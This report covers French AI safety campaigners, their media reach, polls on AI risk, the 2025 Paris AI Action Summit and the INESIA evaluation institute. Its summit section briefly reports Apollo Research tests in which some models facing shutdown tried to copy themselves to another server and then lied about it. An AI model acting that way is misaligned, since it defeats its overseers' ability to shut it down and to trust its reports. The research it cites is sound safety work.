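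CeSIA spent about 20 hours on Ego's video, checking facts, refining arguments and suggesting angles. It spent about ten hours advising another channel, IA Mania, on a video that drew 25,000 views. Ego's video drew about 200,000 views per hour of advice, compared with 2,500 for IA Mania's, probably mostly because of the size of the creators' existing audiences. CeSIA worked with nine YouTubers, but nearly all the reach it has documented comes from Ego's video.

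CeSIA also calculated that the video had reached almost 10% of French YouTube users, assuming that half the population uses the site. Half the population is about 34 million people, and three million views is 9% of that. But view counts include repeat views, people who leave after a minute, and viewers in places such as Belgium, Quebec and Senegal. If a quarter of the views came from abroad and each viewer clicked 1.2 times on average, the video reached about 1.9 million people in France, or between 5% and 6% of the country's YouTube users. That is still a large audience for an organisation that had eight employees.

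CeSIA's founders added that the video might have had more views than any AI safety video in any other language. If that was true, it no longer is, because 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, reports that its English-language video *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* has passed ten million views. But English has four or five times as many speakers as French, so Ego's video did better relative to its potential audience.

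CeSIA's contribution to this success is harder to judge. Ego might well have made a video about AI risk without any help, in which case CeSIA improved its accuracy but did not create its audience. CeSIA argues for this kind of work on the grounds that people trust the creators they follow, and so may be more receptive to a warning from them than from an institution. That is plausible, but view counts do not measure what viewers believed afterwards, or for how long.

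Campaigners in other countries have reached the same conclusion about creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety groups were approaching science educators and people who already made videos about AI, including the hosts of Veritasium, a channel with more than 20 million subscribers. ControlAI, a British non-profit, said such partnerships had expanded its reach. One of its joint videos was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which shows how competition for clicks can sensationalise a subject.

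### Podcasts, newspapers and broadcasters

Pause IA has relied more on one spokesman, Maxime Fournes. PauseAI calls him "a key voice in French media" and reports that he has taken part in television discussions and many podcasts, with many episodes above 100,000 views. Forty episodes of that size would match Ego's video in views, but a podcast guest usually has much longer to explain his views. PauseAI does not name the television programmes or the other guests, so it is unclear whether anyone on them argued against him.

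PauseAI counts about 30 press articles, or a little more than one a month over the two years Fournes spent building up the association. PauseAI published no list of them, and a paragraph in a local paper counts as much as a page in a national one.

People who wanted stricter rules on advanced AI often appeared in national newspapers by writing opinion articles. Le Monde printed the fourteen specialists' reply on foundation models in 2023, and Le Nouvel Obs printed Pause IA's article in spring 2026. An opinion article lets campaigners make their case in their own words, but readers know it presents one side. The Pause IA survey that Le Monde reported that spring was part of a campaign about jobs, and it may have been harder to get press coverage for extinction.

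The Paris summit of February 2025 put AI on the front pages but did less to advance the campaigners' argument. In the days before it opened, Le Monde gave space to the Hiatus coalition, which objects to AI's present harms. Le Point, a weekly news magazine, commissioned a poll for the summit asking whether France could become a leader in AI and whether the country should invest in it first. Nobody seems to have measured how much airtime each side had that week.

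Online media gave the subject more time. On 25 January 2026, HugoDécrypte, a French news channel with a large young audience, published a 71-minute interview with Yoshua Bengio. According to Stellar Moments' *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he explained, among other things, why people could not simply unplug a dangerous system. Bengio is a native French speaker and, like LeCun, a Turing Award winner, so he gave French journalists an alternative to interviewing either a famous sceptic or an unknown campaigner.

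Less than a month later, during the AI summit in New Delhi, Arthur Mensch of Mistral gave interviews to Le Monde and France Inter, the main public radio station. He described the warnings of two American competitors, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, as mostly distraction tactics, and said the real risk in the near future was AI's influence on how people think and vote. Listeners could easily have applied his remarks to Bengio, who sells no AI, and to the French campaigners too, though he was not answering them.

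French writers usually call people who fear a catastrophe "doomers", a word borrowed from English. Noyon pairs it with "boomers", for those who expect superintelligence to liberate humanity, and points out that both camps believe superintelligence is coming. He also describes joking with "anti-doomer" colleagues about whether humanity had a 10% or a 90% chance of dying out before 2030. The word "doomers" covers people with very different demands, since CeSIA's programme of audits and incident reports has little to do with anyone's estimate of when a catastrophe might happen. The union magazine NVO uses "croyance" (belief) instead, which places the whole subject outside science.

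### Coverage in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the campaigners no longer had to persuade editors that the subject deserved space. On 4 September Le Grand Continent, a French geopolitics review, published *Bernie Sanders : « Nous devons mettre l’IA en pause. IMMÉDIATEMENT »* (Puel, 2026), on the American senator's demand for an immediate pause. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and warned that AI systems could escape meaningful human control. The next day the review published *L'appel d'un ingénieur pour ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Saillofest, 2026), on a leading Anthropic engineer who put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the next few years above 10%. Within a week the large AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

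The tone of some coverage had also changed. In 2024 the parliamentary rapporteurs had classed the subject among "scénarios à la Terminator". Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) examines five routes to disaster in turn, including a system that pursues its goal at humanity's expense, biological weapons and nuclear war. The article, which first appeared in The Conversation, suggests that the most credible danger may be AI's effect on societies through unemployment, disinformation and division. A sceptic could agree with that, but the article considers the other scenarios before setting them aside.

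A senator, an engineer and several chief executives, all American, made this news. The French campaigners had argued for years that the question was serious, but when the press took it up, journalists had more famous people to quote. In reply, LeCun dismissed the danger, and critics such as Thibault Prévost asked who gained from the fear. That question would have been a weaker objection to Pause IA, which has to appeal for donations to pay its staff.

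### What CeSIA asked the public

CeSIA had meanwhile looked for evidence that the public already agreed with it. In early May 2026, three weeks before a meeting of G7 ministers in Paris, it published the results of its OpinionWay survey. Only 8% of respondents wanted to speed up the development of AI in France and Europe, while 42% wanted a strong slowdown or a temporary pause. Asked what AI should aim for above all, 62% chose "safety, rights and ethics" and 21% "performance and innovation". Of those surveyed, 75% feared losing control of some AI systems, and 78% were worried that AI could help someone design chemical or biological weapons. Nearly eight in ten supported international agreements to ban uses and capabilities that threaten human life or fundamental rights.

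CeSIA's announcement does not give the number of respondents, the dates of the interviews or the full questions. OpinionWay normally works with online panels of about 1,000 adults. For an unrelated survey in February 2026, OpinionWay (2026) questioned 1,013 people and set quotas for sex, age, occupation, region and size of town. A sample of that size would give a margin of error of about three percentage points on the 42% and less than two on the 8%. Sampling error is therefore a minor problem compared with the choice of questions.

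CeSIA presents the French as united against accelerating AI development, but only half of respondents chose either acceleration (8%) or a slowdown (42%). The other half were presumably content with the present pace or had no opinion. An AI company could use the same figures to announce that most French people do not want a slowdown.

The choice between "safety, rights and ethics" and "performance and innovation" is also uneven, because the first option combines three things that almost everyone values. Someone who cares about privacy may pick it without having thought about loss of control. The question about the proposed ban has a similar problem, since few people will tell an interviewer they oppose banning something that threatens human life. A tougher question would include a drawback, such as slower medical research or greater dependence on American suppliers.

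Questions about worry are also easy to agree with because they suggest the danger to the respondent. Many people had probably never considered that AI might help to make a chemical weapon until OpenAI's critics or an interviewer raised the idea. "Loss of control over some systems" can also mean many things, from a delivery robot that blocks the pavement to the end of human government. Still, the 75% shows that most people did not find the idea absurd, which the Commission de l'IA had not conceded.

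None of this means that OpinionWay falsified anything. A client influences a poll mainly by choosing the subject, and companies do this too. In 2023 Harris Interactive asked about generative AI at work, and *L’intelligence artificielle dans le monde du travail* (Lévy, Reich and Ollivier, 2023) described the French as divided but mostly hostile. Two years later the company ran a survey linked to Google on digital technology in general. *Les enjeux du numérique et du développement de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (Gérard, Reich and Riedler, 2025) reported that most people thought digital technology had been good for French companies and society, though they were more guarded about AI.

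### Independent polls and the effect of wording

The polling company Cluster17 questioned 2,242 people for Le Point on 15 and 16 April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter and months before the Commission de l'IA began its work. In Cluster17's *Regard des Français sur le développement de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), 28% called the development of AI a danger to humanity, 8% called it progress, and 51% said it was both, so 79% saw some danger to humanity.

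Cluster17 interpreted the results as showing a divide between an optimistic elite and a pessimistic working class. Only 13% of managers and professionals chose "danger" alone, compared with 37% of manual workers. But 64% of the managers and 40% of the workers answered "both", so the share who saw a danger was 77% in each group. Managers were more likely to see progress as well. Education shows the same pattern, with totals of 74% for people with a master's degree or more and 76% for people who left school without the baccalauréat.

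Scepticism, in the sense of denying that AI is dangerous, was therefore never the majority view in France. It is less clear whether most people rejected LeCun's narrower claim about human extinction, because "danger to humanity" could also mean mass unemployment or a generation that cannot write.

Le Point commissioned a second poll for the summit, of 1,543 people between 4 and 7 February 2025. In Cluster17's *Le regard des Français sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), 49% described AI as progress and 25% as a threat. The share who saw progress was six times as high as two years earlier, but the figures are not directly comparable because Cluster17 had removed the answer "both", replaced "danger" with "threat" and left out the words about humanity. Many respondents who would have said "both" evidently chose progress instead.

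The two polls had one question in common, on whether to regulate AI's development. The share who wanted to regulate it fell from 80% to 74%, and the share who wanted to leave it free rose from 6% to 14%. The change is well outside the margin of error. Ego's video appeared before the second poll, so if it made its viewers more cautious, other influences on the public were stronger. By then more than half of respondents had used AI, and familiarity may have reassured some of them.

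In September 2026, Public First polled people in six Western countries about human extinction for Politico. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (Loupia, 2026) reported that 62.3% of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Only the Germans and the Spanish were clearly less worried. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) put the share in the United States at about two thirds. French and American opinion was therefore similar, even though the two countries' best-known AI scientists had given the public very different advice.

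Public First's question is much closer than the earlier ones to what the campaigners mean, but one person may use "moderate" for a 1% chance and another for 30%. The interviews also took place during the September warnings, so the result may partly reflect what people had just read.

Levy (2026), in *IA avancée*, also reports this poll's result on whether to suspend work on the most advanced models. This result is useful to compare with the other polls that included an option to stop or slow AI.

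| Poll | What respondents could support | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 poll cited by the Commission de l'IA | A pause in AI development | 68% |
| Cluster17, April 2023 | Preventing AI's development | 8% |
| Cluster17, February 2025 | Preventing AI's development | 5% |
| OpinionWay for CeSIA, May 2026 | Slowing development strongly or pausing it temporarily | 42% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | Suspending development of the most advanced models | 48.3% |

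The two results from 2023 are 60 points apart, and opinion cannot have moved that far within a year. The questions were worded differently. "Pause" sounds temporary and prudent, while "prevent" sounds permanent and covers every kind of AI. Cluster17 also offered regulation as a middle course. Pause IA does not want to prevent AI's development in general, so the 8% and 5% do not measure support for its programme. The 48.3% comes closest because that question concerned only the most advanced models. Pause IA's central demand therefore seems to divide the country roughly in half. That is remarkable support for an idea that French officials treated as eccentric, but well short of the nearly 70% mandate that Pause IA has claimed.

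Opinion of AI had probably worsened before September. In June 2026 the polling company Elabe asked 1,503 adults whether AI was primarily a threat or an opportunity. 54% answered "threat" and 45% "opportunity", 罗 (2026) reported in *法国调查显示公众对人工智能态度分化明显* for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In Cluster17's 2025 poll, 25% saw a threat and 26% chose neither answer. Even if everyone in the second group had chosen "threat", the total would have been 51%, still below Elabe's figure. The comparison is rough because different companies ran the polls and worded the questions differently.

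Elabe's respondents had almost no way to avoid taking a side, which people often do when they can. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, analysed a nine-country survey and found that between 41% and 45% of people in France, Germany, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral answers or did not know what to think of AI's merits. Dessewffy concluded that Europeans want rules rather than bans, which agrees with both Cluster17 polls and with most of what CeSIA proposes. With so many people undecided, headline figures can also move quickly after a serious accident, or after a year without one.

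### Worry, votes and the 2027 presidential election

Many of the people who call AI a threat also use it. According to Boursorama's report on the Elabe poll, *L'IA est utilisée par deux Français sur trois* (2026), two thirds of the French use AI. Chauvin's *Un sondage l'affirme* (September 2026) described an Ipsos survey in which the French trusted AI assistants more than politicians or members of the government. That result may reflect opinions of French politicians more than opinions of AI, but it suggests that people who worry about AI may not behave like campaigners.

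People can worry about a subject without making it a political priority. In a February 2025 Cluster17 poll, 73% of respondents agreed that France had more urgent sectors than AI, and 27% wanted the country to invest in AI first. The question was about public money, so a voter who wanted strict safety rules could have given the majority answer. To learn how much catastrophic risk matters to voters, a polling company would have to ask them to rank it against purchasing power, hospitals and crime.

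Jobs seem more likely to influence votes. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) draws on a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries. Support for strict rules on AI at work was highest in a scenario where people lost jobs and companies made no extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. These scenarios changed preferences among voters on the left and right, including the radical right. Given these results, Pause IA's decision to begin its 2026 campaign with employment makes sense.

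Polls linking AI with the presidential election due in spring 2027 have mostly treated AI as a campaign tool. Ifop's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026), which surveyed 1,000 people on 16 and 17 July, found that the use of AI in the campaign mainly inspired fear and distrust. In Ipsos' *IA & Politique* (2026), 28% of respondents expected to use AI to get information about the election. These people may ask a chatbot which candidate to vote for without ever hearing a candidate's view on whether more advanced AI should be built.

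No party or presidential candidate appears to have made catastrophic risk a campaign theme. A few politicians have taken individual positions, such as the two French members of the European Parliament who signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, but their signatures do not commit their parties. When the deputy Paul Midy raised frontier models in the Assemblée nationale, he was worried about losing access to them.

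CeSIA says majorities across the political spectrum support its proposals, and independent 2025 figures from Cluster17 partly back this up. Cluster17 found that 87% of Socialist voters chose regulation, as did 84% of voters for La France insoumise on the radical left, 74% for Macron's party Renaissance, 67% for the Republicans and 65% for the National Rally. The share fell below half only among voters for Reconquête, Éric Zemmour's far-right party, at 46%, and that group was probably small. But "regulate" can mean anything from labelling AI images to banning superintelligence.

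Such broad agreement gives candidates little reason to campaign on the subject, because it does not distinguish one candidate from another. Campaigning on it would become useful only if a rival openly opposed safety rules or someone proposed a measure that divides voters, such as a pause.

In the 2025 poll, 56% of Renaissance voters wanted France to invest in AI first, about twice the national share, and only 10% called AI a threat. The official reports of 2024, which called for investment and were dismissive of talk of catastrophe, were much closer to the views of the president's voters than to those of the country as a whole.

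## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

On 10 and 11 February 2025, France hosted the third in a series of international AI summits, with India as co-chair. The British government had started the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the risks of frontier models, including loss of control, and South Korea continued it in Seoul in May 2024. The Paris summit was an excellent opportunity for French campaigners, because it brought heads of government to France as part of a series that had begun with the campaigners' subject. But the French organisers set the programme and wanted to focus on other topics.

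### From safety to action

Two pieces of work from earlier summits carried over to Paris. At Bletchley, governments had asked for a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. In Seoul, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. The think tank CFG explains that these frameworks were supposed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless the company mitigated them.

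Early signs suggested that France would not be keen to continue this work. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, pointed out that France had signed international declarations about grave threats from AI while playing down those threats.

Emmanuel Macron chose Anne Bouverot, who had just co-chaired the sceptical Commission de l'IA, to prepare the summit. Under her, the "AI Safety Summit" became the "AI Action Summit", with five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The agenda did not mention the risk that AI might escape human control. Bouverot told an interviewer before the summit that there was "no evidence of that risk today", and she recalled the time of the Bletchley summit as "a bit of a science fiction moment".

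Bouverot's phrase "no evidence" was too strong. Two months earlier, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had put several models in a fictional scenario where they faced being shut down. Some tried to copy themselves to another server, and some lied about it afterwards. The attempts failed and the scenario was invented, so Bouverot could reasonably have called the evidence weak. She also said she wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed, and the Bletchley report was the most serious attempt to establish one.

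She gave her fullest account of the summit's aims on 5 February to the foreign affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament (*Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères*, 2025). She wanted to make AI more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education. Her economic aim, which she called "clear", was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. The diplomatic aim was a final declaration that expressed a consensus on inclusive development. She told the deputies that the more people understand AI and experiment with it, the more they see that it "n'est pas de la science-fiction, mais un outil concret" (is a practical tool, not science fiction).

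The deputies did not press her on the point. Twenty of them asked questions that morning, on subjects including the Chinese model DeepSeek, electricity, jobs, schools, racism and child abuse images. Nobody asked whether people could lose control of AI. Jean-Paul Lecoq, a Communist, came closest. He recalled that an ethics commission had curbed cloning, and asked whether a similar body could limit AI, especially in weapons. The representative of Google France answered that the national ethics committee was already working on the subject. The campaigners had by then spent months talking to officials, but nobody there represented them.

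Trust was the closest of the summit's five themes to the campaigners' concerns, but it was partly about cybersecurity. ANSSI's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) describes how the agency used this part of the summit to present its work on AI and cybersecurity, which is what its staff mean by *sécurité*.

Bouverot told journalists, "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks" (The News International, 2025). That fairly describes her aim, and few campaigners would have objected to a summit that also discussed benefits. Macron seems to have made no widely quoted remark about catastrophic risk during the two days. The line his critics remember from his keynote is "We want to accelerate, we want to reduce the gap" (La Quadrature du Net, *AI Action Summit*).

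### How the campaigners got in

CeSIA worked mainly through official channels, starting with a consultation before the summit. Make.org, an online consultation platform, asked the public, "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" According to its *Report of the citizen consultation* (2024), 11,661 people answered. The Future Society, a think tank, consulted more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits and unions.

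The results covered safety, education, the environment and other subjects. According to The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*, participants supported "clear thresholds for oversight" and a report card showing whether companies had kept their promises. They also wanted international scientific cooperation on AI risks.

CeSIA says that the final report of the expert consultation cited its contribution 11 times, though nobody outside the organisation seems to have checked the count. If the count is right, the editors found CeSIA's ideas useful, but they were a sympathetic audience, since The Future Society later organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines with CeSIA. The summit's organisers did not have to act on the report.

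CeSIA also helped organise a symposium on AI safety in Paris in the months before the summit. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dan Nechita, who had worked on the AI Act for the European Parliament. CeSIA reports that everyone on the panel was interested in red lines, which is not very surprising given that Bengio and Russell were on the programme.

The Turing Dialogues, CeSIA's round tables, were an official side event and ran through January and February. The group obtained a second official side event for the last morning of the summit. Sorbonne University's *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks* announced a two-hour discussion on 11 February about the role of AI safety institutes, with the British institute taking part. The organisers hoped that the EU's AI Office and France's own institute, then less than two weeks old, would also join.

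This was real access for an organisation less than a year old, but the "official" label was common. Bouverot spoke of about a hundred events in Paris that week, and the heads of government were elsewhere on the morning of the 11th.

People concerned with safety also met outside the main hall. The Future of Life Institute had been holding "AI Safety Breakfasts" in Paris since the previous summer, and Bello interviewed Russell at the first one (*Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1*, 2024). Just before the summit, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held a conference in the city. *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of slides by Knott, a New Zealand computer scientist who attended, records an argument made there that rival countries have a selfish interest in cooperating against AGI, first through domestic laws and then internationally. The journalist Maria Ressa told the same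 conference that the online information system now rewards lying.

The government did include scientists in the wider week of events. On 6 February, Bouverot opened a conference on AI, science and society, which drew more than 3,800 participants according to the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. Some of the week's sessions were mostly about safety. John McDermid, a British safety engineer who attended five days of events, wrote in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* that they had convinced him that safety "in all its forms" is a global challenge (McDermid, 2025).

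### Pause IA outside the hall

Pause IA planned a conference for the weekend before the summit under the working title "Solutions Forum for Human-Compatible AI". Its *Presentation Document* lists plenary talks, round tables, a competition for young researchers and a presentation of the association's draft treaty. The association hoped to attract more than ten partner organisations and influence the discussions at the summit. When it wrote the document, it had not confirmed a venue or chosen between Saturday and Sunday. It is unclear whether the conference took place.

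The international movement PauseAI called for demonstrations from 7 to 11 February and told supporters in *Next International Protest* that the summit would be a lost opportunity without a focus on safety. In *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)*, PauseAI NYC counted 17 other participating cities and hoped to persuade a few influential people at the summit to be "the adults in the room". PauseAI does not seem to have published attendance figures for Paris or anywhere else.

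PauseAI also ran a petition asking the organisers and national delegations to make safety the focus of this summit and later ones, according to a message to its signatories (Vinje, 2025). In London, campaigners told the local newspaper Westminster Extra that they wanted the decision-makers in Paris to agree on an "AI Pause Treaty" (*Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*). A host could change the agenda, but no summit negotiates a treaty in two days, so the treaty demand was mainly a way of publicising the idea.

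Besides launching Hiatus, the critics of present harms organised their own events. On 7 February, students blocked a building on the Condorcet campus to try to get classes cancelled and start a debate about AI, according to the Assemblée Générale Anti-Industrielle Parisienne's *Des membres de l'AGAIP bloquent l'EHESS en réponse au Sommet pour l'Action* (2025). A counter-summit was planned for the afternoon of 10 February at the Théâtre de la Concorde. Nouvel Hay (2025), citing the essayist Éric Sadin, expected about twenty speakers, including teachers, translators, dubbing actors and trade unionists, who would describe what AI was already doing to their work.

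### The declaration

Heads of government had almost nothing to negotiate in Paris because the text was ready before they arrived. The newsletter Transformer had published a leaked draft the week before, and its article *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* found the final version identical. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that EU governments finished voting on the text at 19:09 on 6 February, before the leaders met, and that all voted in favour.

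PauseAI's demonstrations began on 7 February, Pause IA had planned its conference for the 8th or 9th, and CeSIA's discussion of safety institutes took place on the 11th. These were all too late to change the declaration. Any influence on it must have come from the work of the previous months, mainly the consultation, CeSIA's symposium and private conversations with officials.

The full text is on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada. It lists six priorities, one of which includes "safe" in a list of seven adjectives. Three sentences cover safety. The signatories write that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there. They promise to continue work on transparency and to keep addressing one kind of risk, the risk to "information integrity", which mainly means disinformation.

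The declaration does not mention loss of control, biological weapons, cyberattacks, red lines, thresholds or the scientific report that governments had asked for at Bletchley. Yet many of the governments that signed it, including France and China, had acknowledged at Bletchley that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Russell called the omission "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude" when he saw the draft.

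About 60 signatories endorsed the declaration. The Canadian list names 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, while CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. A British spokesperson complained that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions of national security. The United States gave no precise reason, according to Euronews (2025), but Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that too much regulation would stifle innovation, and told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

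The two countries refused for opposite reasons, so France could not have satisfied both by changing the passage on safety. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended, mentions a report in The Times that Washington had set conditions: no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published text discusses the environment and cites the UN several times, but it does not mention existential risk. The French organisers had their own reasons for leaving that subject out, so the American demand, if there was one, may have made no difference.

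### Investment and the back room

The summit's greatest success was financial. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, more than four times the €25 billion of public money that the Commission de l'IA had wanted over five years. Ursula von der Leyen then announced a plan for €200 billion across Europe. The entrepreneurs were less confident than these sums suggest. Fortune (2025) found the talk on the sidelines "sobering" and Europe's weak position in the AI race painfully apparent.

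Bouverot's two projects also went ahead. The foundation for AI in the public interest opened as Current AI with $400 million, according to techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* This was about 15% of the five-year budget of €2.5 billion that the committee's chairman had mentioned when he questioned Bouverot. The coalition for sustainable AI had 91 partners.

Ninety-six experts worked on Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, with advisers from 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. TechUK put its publication first among the summit's outcomes, but Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the organisers relegated discussion of it to a back room. He adds that participants hurriedly organised their own talks on new security threats and the companies' safety frameworks in hotels around Paris.

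*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, written for RUSI by Siméon Campos of SaferAI and his colleague Chloé Touzet, describes banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". From Campos's point of view the slogan was ironic, because a hundred scientists who had written a report on AI safety were down the corridor. The slogan is close to a phrase of the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had written before the summit that governments should be guided by science and not science fiction. She told Stanford HAI that it was "quite an energizing summit". The programme had no session for companies to report on the promises they had made in Seoul.

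An account published by the UN's AI for Good programme is more favourable to the organisers. It describes the report as long and "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that sought "tools not rules", and reports that a former Chinese ambassador to Britain summed it up as "TL:DR" ("too long; didn't read") (AI for Good). The report's length was a reason to present it well, but does not explain why the declaration left it out.

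Several companies kept their Seoul promises anyway. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford welcomed new safety commitments from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and asked where Mistral's was. Mistral, France's leading developer, had also signed up in Seoul, so if France had wanted to follow up on the promises as host, it would have had to start by awkwardly questioning its own leading company.

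### INESIA

On 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit, the French minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, announced the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA). It was France's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had set up after the Bletchley summit.

INESIA groups four existing public bodies: the national testing laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a team of state data scientists who analyse digital platforms for regulators (LNE, 2025). The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, leads the group, according to InDiplomacy.

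INESIA's remit combines national security with public confidence. LNE writes that trust is fundamental to widespread adoption of AI, and Chappaz hoped that the institute would help people to use AI "in confidence". The government therefore presented evaluation as a way to increase AI use. CeSIA also wants independent evaluation, but as a check that might keep a dangerous model off the market. The same tests could serve both purposes, but INESIA has no announced power to block a model after a bad result.

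Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* describes the institute's mission as bringing together national specialists already at work, and the government does not seem to have announced a separate budget or staff for it. LNE could contribute experience from more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over 15 years, covering language, images and robotics. Much of that work predates ChatGPT, though, and testing whether a robot recognises an obstacle is poor preparation for testing whether a frontier model can help make a weapon.

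The government's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025) called INESIA "une première en Europe". Britain had founded its institute in 2023, so this could be true only of the European Union. In *The AI Race*, the lawyer Stéphanie De Giovanni (2025) more modestly describes INESIA's creation as fulfilling a commitment France had made in Seoul.

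### Verdicts on the summit

Bengio thought that world leaders should have taken the risks much more seriously and that "the summit missed this opportunity", as quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Dario Amodei of Anthropic used almost the same words. Other company heads, including Sundar Pichai of Google and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, preferred to talk about getting people to adopt AI. Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, defended the meeting, saying that the right people were there and having the right conversations, even if the official results showed little progress.

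Campos and Touzet called the summit "a setback for global AI risk management". They found some consolation in the research presented at side events and in the early drafts of the EU's Code of Practice. They also thought Britain's refusal to sign suggested that it might defend what Bletchley had begun. This was optimistic, since the British complaint was about national security, and within days of the summit the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

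Others were glad that the summit dropped the subject. An article in Tech Policy Press, "AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance", argues that governments had never known how to handle the fear of extinction. They were embarrassed to endorse it and afraid to dismiss it, so they fell back on the elastic term "AI safety", which also covers national security, cyberattacks and disinformation. The diagnosis is shrewd, but the article itself accepts that these other risks are real. Of the three, only disinformation made it into the declaration's promises, so the organisers had dropped practical dangers along with the speculative one.

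The summit shifted attention from catastrophic risk mainly to investment, and only some critics of AI's present harms were even partly satisfied. Müller and Spielkamp, who run AlgorithmWatch, wrote in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that the debate on AI's own sustainability had entered international politics "to stay". But Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of current harms "notably muted" as well, and Hiatus opposed the whole event. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reports worry among participants about the push for deregulation, but also a consensus that the summit had left more room for competing views of AI.

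Konstantinos Komaitis (2025), in *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities*, compared the event to the Olympics, which raise the host's profile. He argued that such summits are not designed to change anything, and that the organisers should rethink the role of everyone other than governments and large companies. On his view, CeSIA's problem was not particular to its message, since an expert on water use or labour law could also have had a side event and 11 citations and had just as little effect on the text.

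### What the campaigners asked for and what they got

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety as the main subject of the summit (PauseAI) | Trust was one theme of five, and the agenda did not mention loss of control |
| A treaty to pause frontier development (Pause IA and PauseAI) | None |
| Red lines (CeSIA) | None |
| Clear thresholds for oversight (expert consultation) | None. The declaration notes the companies' voluntary commitments |
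| A report card on companies' promises (expert consultation) | None. The programme had no follow-up session, though several companies published frameworks |
| International scientific cooperation on AI risks (expert consultation) | Renewed support for a UN scientific panel that governments had already agreed to create |
| A French body to evaluate AI (CeSIA) | INESIA |

The consultation's proposals on other subjects were more successful. Participants wanted action on AI's environmental impact and on uses in the public interest, and the summit produced an environmental coalition and a public-interest foundation. But Bouverot had already been planning both, and even on these subjects the organisers adopted only voluntary measures. The declaration contains none of the mandatory efficiency standards that participants had asked for. Proposals seem to have succeeded when they matched something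 the organisers already wanted to do.

The summit's programme is a better measure of the campaigners' influence than its declaration. About 60 governments had to accept the declaration, the new American administration was hostile to the whole subject, and the French might have resisted a stronger text even from their own advisers. The same obstacles would apply to a treaty or red lines. But the organisers controlled the programme, and could have put Bengio's report in the main hall and given the companies an hour to present their frameworks without asking anyone's permission. They chose not to, after a year in which CeSIA had been talking to French officials.

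INESIA is the only request that the government granted, and CeSIA may have played a part in creating it. Before the summit, the group wrote that it was advising the government on the new body and had close links with LNE, but nobody in government seems to have confirmed this publicly. CeSIA also expected LNE to set up the institute, whereas the government gave the lead to the defence secretariat and made LNE one of four members. CeSIA was therefore probably not at the centre of the decision.

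The idea had other, more powerful supporters. Institut Montaigne had proposed a French evaluation authority before CeSIA existed, citing the British and American examples. The Commission de l'IA had also wanted this capacity, and France had made its commitment in Seoul. France was also about to host a summit, and having no institute of its own would have been embarrassing. INESIA would very likely have existed without CeSIA, although CeSIA's advice may have affected what INESIA's staff thought they should test.

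## French state policy in 2026 and the campaigners' part in it

Before the Paris summit, its organiser, Anne Bouverot, said she saw "no evidence" that AI might escape human control. Twenty-one months later, President Macron signed a declaration that lists loss of control among the risks of frontier models. French ministers now attribute this shift to the accidents of summer 2026, but the government's language had begun to change before then.

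### From New Delhi to Evian

India hosted the next AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and more than 80 countries sent delegations. They organised their final declaration around seven "chakras", including safe and trustworthy AI, and stated for each that any measures would be voluntary. *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, a newsletter CeSIA sent the following week, counted 15 uses of "voluntary" in the declaration, more than of any other word except "AI".

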